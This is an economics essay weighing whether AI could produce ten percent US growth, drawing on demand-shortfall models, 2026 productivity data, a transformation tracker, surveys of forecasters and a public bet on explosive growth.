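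An economy is not in recession if nominal GDP grows by 6 percent while prices fall by 2 percent, because real GDP is then growing by about 8 percent. That would be one of the fastest booms in American history, although it could still be a terrible time to be an office worker.

Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* makes a related objection. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so it can't rise while all of them fall. In the scenario, workers' share of income drops from 56 to 46 percent, but owners receive the 10 percentage points that workers lose. Owners spend some of that income and save the rest, and AI companies are already using other people's savings to build data centres. Halperin similarly replied that income equals output, so the money has to go somewhere.

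Lower profits at one company can also leave other people with more to spend. Citrini expects AI to wipe out the profit margins of delivery apps such as DoorDash. Barro points out in *Good Things Are Good* that customers, couriers and restaurants would share the savings and could spend them on other things.

Another reply, from the trading firm Citadel Securities, is that replacing office workers would take vastly more computing than people use now (Fortune, 2026). If firms automated as fast as Citrini imagines, computing would become more expensive, and for some tasks it might cost more than a worker. But computing is getting cheaper and supply is growing fast, so this objection challenges the 2028 date more than the mechanism.

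The reply that income equals output is correct, but it doesn't rule out a slump. It applies to what the economy produces, which can be far less than it could produce. If owners save more than firms want to invest, some goods go unsold. Statisticians count unsold stock as investment, so GDP can hold up for a few months, but then firms cut production. The result would be an ordinary recession rather than ghost GDP, because output and income would fall together, leaving machines idle, until owners saved only as much as firms wanted to invest.

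### When demand could fail

Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out when this could happen. He starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so the island produces only the 200 items the owners want, although its machines could produce 10,000.

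He then turns this into a model in which

output = baseline spending / (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

In a numerical example, workers begin with 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners receive the rest and spend 20 cents. Together they spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar and save the other 38. With baseline spending, which doesn't depend on income, of 38, output is 38 / 0.38, or 100. AI then cuts prices by 30 percent and workers' share of income to 5 percent. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, because people already have enough of most things. Average spending from each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents, and output drops to 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

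Imas considers such a collapse in workers' share unlikely, but output can fall in his equation without one. With baseline spending at 40, output falls below its old level as soon as workers' share drops below 57 percent. The model has no investment, so it makes the extreme assumption that whatever owners save leaves the economy. Imas acknowledges this and adds investment in a second version.

Before AI, firms in that version invest 15 percent of output, and capital is worth three years of output. After workers' share collapses, firms would have to invest more than half of output to keep output at 100. Imas calls this unrealistic unless firms find many more profitable projects. Lower interest rates could encourage investment, but once rates reach their lower limit, output falls to about 37.

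A ten percent boom would consist of such projects. The fully automated economy described earlier has to save 45 percent of national income to grow that fast, so owners who wanted to save half would supply about enough. The return on its machines is 28 percent a year, which would give firms a strong reason to borrow those savings.

The machines would keep earning that much only if people eventually bought what they made. Firms can build machines to build more machines for years, but they will stop if they expect the machines' owners to want nothing more and everyone else to have no income. Imas doubts that the owners would run out of things to want. People once didn't want air conditioning or video games, and AI might offer longer lives or personal companions. A boom in new goods would help sustain demand, even if it made measured GDP grow more slowly.

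Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show how a slump could happen under much milder assumptions. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners also value wealth for its own sake. AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and could eventually raise output by 10 percent. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, output falls by 7 percent instead. Each firm automates to cut its own costs, but when all firms do this, workers earn less and buy less of what the firms produce.

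If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. The bank has to accept some inflation at first. Real wages must fall for a while because firms need fewer workers, and since money wages hardly fall, prices have to rise. Later the natural rate of interest falls below its old level, because investment slows and workers' share of income is still lower than before. If the natural rate falls far enough, the central bank can't cut its own rate enough to restore full employment.

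The 10 percent gain in this model is a total, not a yearly rate. If output grew by 10 percent every year, owners would expect to become much richer and so consume more, and firms would invest more. Fornaro and Wolf accept that this kind of AI might raise demand. The danger of a slump is therefore greatest when AI replaces many workers but improves productivity only a little. A slump could keep ten percent growth from starting, but it is less likely once machines are multiplying fast.

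Imas also describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which people save too little instead of too much. Young workers' savings pay for the capital stock. Longer-lasting software raises programmers' wages at first but later competes with programmers for work, so wages and savings fall. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level, and the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

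### What redistribution and central banks can do

Central banks can do little about who receives the income. In the Citrini scenario, total spending is already growing by 5 percent or more, so a central bank targeting 5 percent growth in nominal income would have no reason to stimulate spending further. Halperin thinks that monetary policy can avoid making the transition worse, but that sharing the gains is a job for governments. He is surprised by how little research there is on the best way to share them.

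Imas prefers a sovereign wealth fund, a public fund that owns shares in companies and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does with its oil money. He would forbid people to sell their stakes, since some would otherwise end up with neither wages nor capital. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. Either policy makes workers cheaper to hire, which limits inflation, and gives them more to spend.

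The size of the necessary transfers depends on how much firms invest. In Imas's second example, if firms still invested 15 percent of output, a government would have to transfer about 53 percent of national income to workers to keep output at 100. If firms invested 30 percent, transfers of 32 percent would be enough. If they invested the 45 percent needed for ten percent growth, the government would have to transfer about 10 percent, roughly twice the share of income the United States now spends on Social Security pensions and disability benefits.

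Larger transfers could slow a boom in an economy already at full capacity. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, employment subsidies increase investment when demand is weak, but at full employment they raise workers' consumption, so the central bank has to raise interest rates and firms invest less. A wealth fund could adjust by paying larger dividends in a slump and reinvesting more of its income in a boom.

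## What the data, the forecasts and the bets show so far

American real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). GDP rose about 1.1 percent over those three months, and the annual rate is the growth that a full year at that pace would bring. Growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

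Growth over longer periods looks much more ordinary.

| United States | Latest growth | Earlier growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Business output | 2.6% (year to third quarter of 2026) | 2.1% in 2007–2019 |
| Business output per hour | 2.4% (year to third quarter of 2026) | 1.5% in 2007–2019, 2.2% since 1947 |
| TFP | 0.8% (2025) | 0.6% in 2007–2019 |
| Capital | 2.7% (2025) | 2.4% in 2007–2019 |
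| Manufacturing output per hour | −0.1% (year to third quarter of 2026) | 0.1% in 2007–2019 |

Output per hour is growing clearly faster than in the 2010s, but only slightly faster than its average since 1947. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics releases *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026).

Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) reports that much of the spending on AI still goes to imports. That spending has not made the total capital stock grow much faster. Capital is growing by 2.7 percent, but with today's technology and workforce it would have to grow by 22.5 percent for GDP to grow by ten percent.

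One series does look like a boom, with output per hour at corporations outside finance rising 5.0 percent over the year. But statisticians estimate these companies' output from their incomes, and profits per unit of output rose 18.7 percent in the same period, so the figure may reflect high profits more than better technology.

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series is designed to separate better technology from harder work. It puts TFP growth at 1.1 percent in the year to mid-2026. Adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and machines, TFP fell by 0.4 percent. These quarterly estimates are rough, but they give no sign that technology has started to improve faster across the economy.

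### Whether AI caused the pickup in productivity

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that AI had only small effects on total productivity. They think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

Alex Imas reads the data more favourably. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he wrote that the official figures, after a large upward revision, were showing signs of gains from AI. He had previously thought the gains were visible only in studies of particular tasks and firms.

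A rough calculation supports the Fed economists. By the estimate in Anthropic's model, people used AI for about 1.4 percent of all human work in mid-2026. If AI saved about a third of the cost of that work, and labour makes up 60 percent of all costs, the total gain so far is

0.014 × 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.003

or 0.3 percent of output. Spread over three years, that is a tenth of a percentage point a year. Output per hour has grown 0.8 points a year faster since 2019 than it did in the previous twelve years, so AI could explain only a small part of the change.

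Surveys of companies show similar results. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked executives at American firms about their use of AI. Adoption was widespread but shallow, and measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The executives expected larger gains later, especially in finance and highly skilled services.

The Fed economists also think that AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the transition is still ahead. They note that AI already seems to be speeding up research, and mention the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

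It may take years to know whether a period of faster growth has begun. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reports that economists recognised the productivity surge of the 1990s only when it was well under way.

### Tests for an approaching singularity

In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether an "economic singularity" was near. He meant a point after which progress in computing and AI makes economic growth rise rapidly. He proposed six signs to look for:

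1. Machines can replace workers easily enough that the elasticity of substitution is above one.
2. Productivity growth is rising.
3. Capital's share of income is rising.
4. The capital stock is growing faster than output.
5. Computers and software make up a growing share of capital.
6. A growing part of productivity growth is missing from the official accounts.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes a successor to his tests, the Transformation Tracker, which the lab updates every month. The tracker keeps the second, third and fifth signs but leaves out the elasticity and the missing productivity because nobody publishes regular, reliable estimates of them.

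The lab also leaves out the ratio of capital to output, because it could move either way. Companies may build many machines before output grows much, which would raise the ratio. But once machines do most of the work, each unit of capital may produce more and more, which would lower it.

The tracker has twelve indicators. Several are shares of income or capital, and others are growth rates for output, productivity and energy use. The most unusual ones measure the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across its whole supply chain. If a product's share reached 100 percent, machines would be making it, and everything needed to make it, without human labour. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

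For each indicator, the lab estimates a trend and the usual size of its fluctuations from data up to 2019. It then simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. A current reading in the top 5 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one in the next 15 percent as mild evidence. A reading in the bottom 20 percent counts as evidence against it.

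| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators | Number | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital | 2 | 0.6 |
| Mild evidence | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation | 4 | 1.8 |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, output per hour and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains | 6 | 7.2 |
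| Contradictory | None | 0 | 2.4 |

The last column is calculated from the cut-off points, on the assumption that nothing has changed since 2010. The actual readings point clearly towards transformation, but the lab sees "no decisive evidence" of it, and the details support its caution. Both strong indicators were already rising before 2019 and have only continued that trend. This counts as evidence because the method is based on the assumption that old trends stopped in 2010. The three measures of growth in output and productivity are all neutral.

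Workers received 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Capital's share must rise if growth is to come from machines that replace workers, but it has been rising for decades without faster growth.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records), and 401 members of the public. The economists included Nobel Prize winners and specialists in AI or technological change.

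The economists' median forecast was for the American economy to grow by about 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above most official and private forecasts. They also forecast growth in a scenario of rapid AI progress. In this scenario, by 2030 AI can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Their median forecast for this scenario was 3.5 percent a year.

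One extra percentage point of annual growth would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. The resulting growth rate would still be ordinary by historical standards, since the American economy grew that fast from 1992 to 2001.

On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Even in that scenario, their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 was 1 to 7 percent. If the remaining 20 percent is split evenly above and below that range, they saw a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent in the rapid scenario. The overall chance of such growth would then be 1.4 percent (10 percent of 14 percent), plus whatever small chance they saw of it with slower AI progress. The chance of ten percent growth would be lower still.

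The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little change. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and human labour will remain a bottleneck in some sectors. Power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build. The population is ageing, immigration is falling, and trade wars or armed conflict could do further damage. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

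Most of those with the highest forecasts expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. A few doubted that American GDP would still mean much in a radically changed world, or even that the United States would still exist.

### Anchoring on the past or extrapolating from the office

The economists forecast low growth mainly because they doubted that better AI would change the economy much, not because they expected AI progress to stall. They gave a 61 percent chance to either moderate or rapid progress, almost the same as the AI experts' 62 percent.

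Their employment forecasts are even more cautious. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline. AI's half amounts to about 10 million jobs, or 6 percent of the workforce. Yet in this scenario, robots learn to do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people twenty years before 2050. Licensing rules and a preference for human service could protect many jobs, but probably not enough to keep losses that low. They seem to have adjusted today's figures rather than worked out what the scenario would mean for employment.

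The growth forecast is easier to defend, because even full automation doesn't guarantee ten percent growth if people save no more than they do now. But a range with an upper end of 7 percent puts very little weight on the possibility that robots will work day and night or that owners will save more.

People at AI companies may be making the opposite mistake by assuming the whole economy is changing as fast as their own sector. According to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity in that sector, which includes software companies, has grown much faster than in the whole economy since generative AI arrived. The acceleration they see is real, but the sector produces only about a twentieth of American GDP, so ten extra percentage points of growth there would add only about half a point to GDP growth.

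Both groups have already erred in the expected direction. AI systems soon surpassed the abilities that several of the low estimates assumed, and Musk has already backed away from his prediction of double-digit growth by mid-2027. The historical growth rate is probably the better guide for the next year or two, but it is a much poorer guide to a world where robots can run factories alone, because growth near 2 percent has always depended on human workers.

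### The bet between Moll and MacAskill

Ben Moll backed his doubts with a bet in August 2026. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms.

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. The bet uses the BEA's official chain-weighted series and counts only humans in the population, even if statisticians someday count AI systems too. If the rise is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the BEA's third estimate for the quarter settles the bet. Later revisions don't change the result.

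Measuring from the previous peak means that recovering from a recession is not enough to reach the threshold. If output per person fell by 10 percent, it would have to rise by 28 percent from the bottom to reach it. The American economy last grew fast enough during the war production boom of 1941 to 1943.

At odds of four to one, it makes sense to bet on such growth for anyone who thinks its chance is above 20 percent, and against it for anyone who thinks the chance is lower. Neither side need believe that the chance is 20 percent. Moll's description of growth above ten percent as "extremely unlikely" suggests a much lower figure.

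Because the threshold is 15 percent, Moll could win the bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth. MacAskill's side would lose even if GDP per person grew by 12 percent a year from 2029 to 2033, a total rise of 76 percent. Of the model results described earlier, Anthropic's extreme scenario would just meet the condition in 2030, with total GDP growing by almost 17 percent, or about 16 percent per person. GATE's result with all its optional brakes on, 12 percent growth, would fall short.

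The bet also uses real GDP, which largely misses free services and gives little weight to goods that have become almost free. A win for Moll's side could therefore mean that AI was weak, that adoption was slow or that GDP largely missed a transformation. It also wouldn't settle what happens after 2033. A win for MacAskill's side would be more informative because it would show that AI could produce a boom large enough to appear in official statistics, though one exceptional year wouldn't show that the boom would last.

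Earlier bets required faster growth but allowed more time. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes two that Matthew Barnett made in 2023, also at four to one. He wins both if world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. He also wins his bet with Ted Sanders if world energy consumption rises that much, so he could win it through an industrial boom that GDP understated.

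His other opponent, the economist Bryan Caplan, expects hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, to stop such growth. Caplan asks how output could grow that fast where people wait a decade for building permits. This is a strong objection to a boom in California, but a global one could begin in countries that grant permits faster.

Barnett and his opponents agreed to pay in shares, because a fixed sum of dollars might be trivial after explosive growth. The payments in the 2026 bet rise with consumer prices but not with incomes, so winning in a boom would be worth less to MacAskill's side than the odds imply.

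### Whether small effects now count against fast growth later

Small effects in 2026 are strong evidence against forecasts of a boom within the next few months, such as GATE's prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027.

They are much weaker evidence about the 2030s. If the share of human work done with AI grew at a constant rate from mid-2026 to its January 2030 level in each of Anthropic's three scenarios, it would develop as follows:

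| Share of human work done with AI | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 8.8% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 19% | 30% |

On the extreme path, AI takes over another 2 percent of human work by mid-2027. At that scenario's cost saving of 55 percent, this adds about 0.6 points to productivity growth. AI then adds about 1.5 points the following year and 3.7 the year after. On the modest path, it adds only about a tenth of a point in each of these years. Economists could easily overlook a 0.6-point effect, because official TFP growth swung from 3.9 percent in 2021 to −1.1 percent in 2022, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series. Productivity data could therefore hardly distinguish the scenarios before 2028, although surveys of how much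 people use AI could do so a year or more earlier.

Gains come even later in models with weak links, where automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. Under such a model, AI should add little to output at this stage, whether or not a boom eventually follows.

Suppose someone started with a 10 percent chance of a boom that would be visible by the end of 2026, a 30 percent chance of one that starts later but before 2040, and a 60 percent chance of neither. If 2026 ends with no visible boom, the chance of a later one rises from 30 to 33 percent, while the chance of any boom before 2040 falls from 40 to 33 percent.

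Earlier technologies took a long time to raise productivity, which explains why AI's effect could still be small. The gains that followed were modest, though, so this history is weak evidence for ten percent growth. The computer boom of the late 1990s raised TFP growth by only about 0.6 percentage points, according to a study that the Forecasting Research Institute cites.

Growth from machines that build machines should be easier to see coming than growth from better software, because factories have to make the machines first. American manufacturing output has grown by only 0.1 percent a year since 2019. Robot production could still rise quickly from its small base, and much of it may happen in China, where American statistics would not count it. But if American manufacturing were still stagnant in 2030, it would seem unlikely that the country could reach ten percent growth through its own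 robots soon afterwards.
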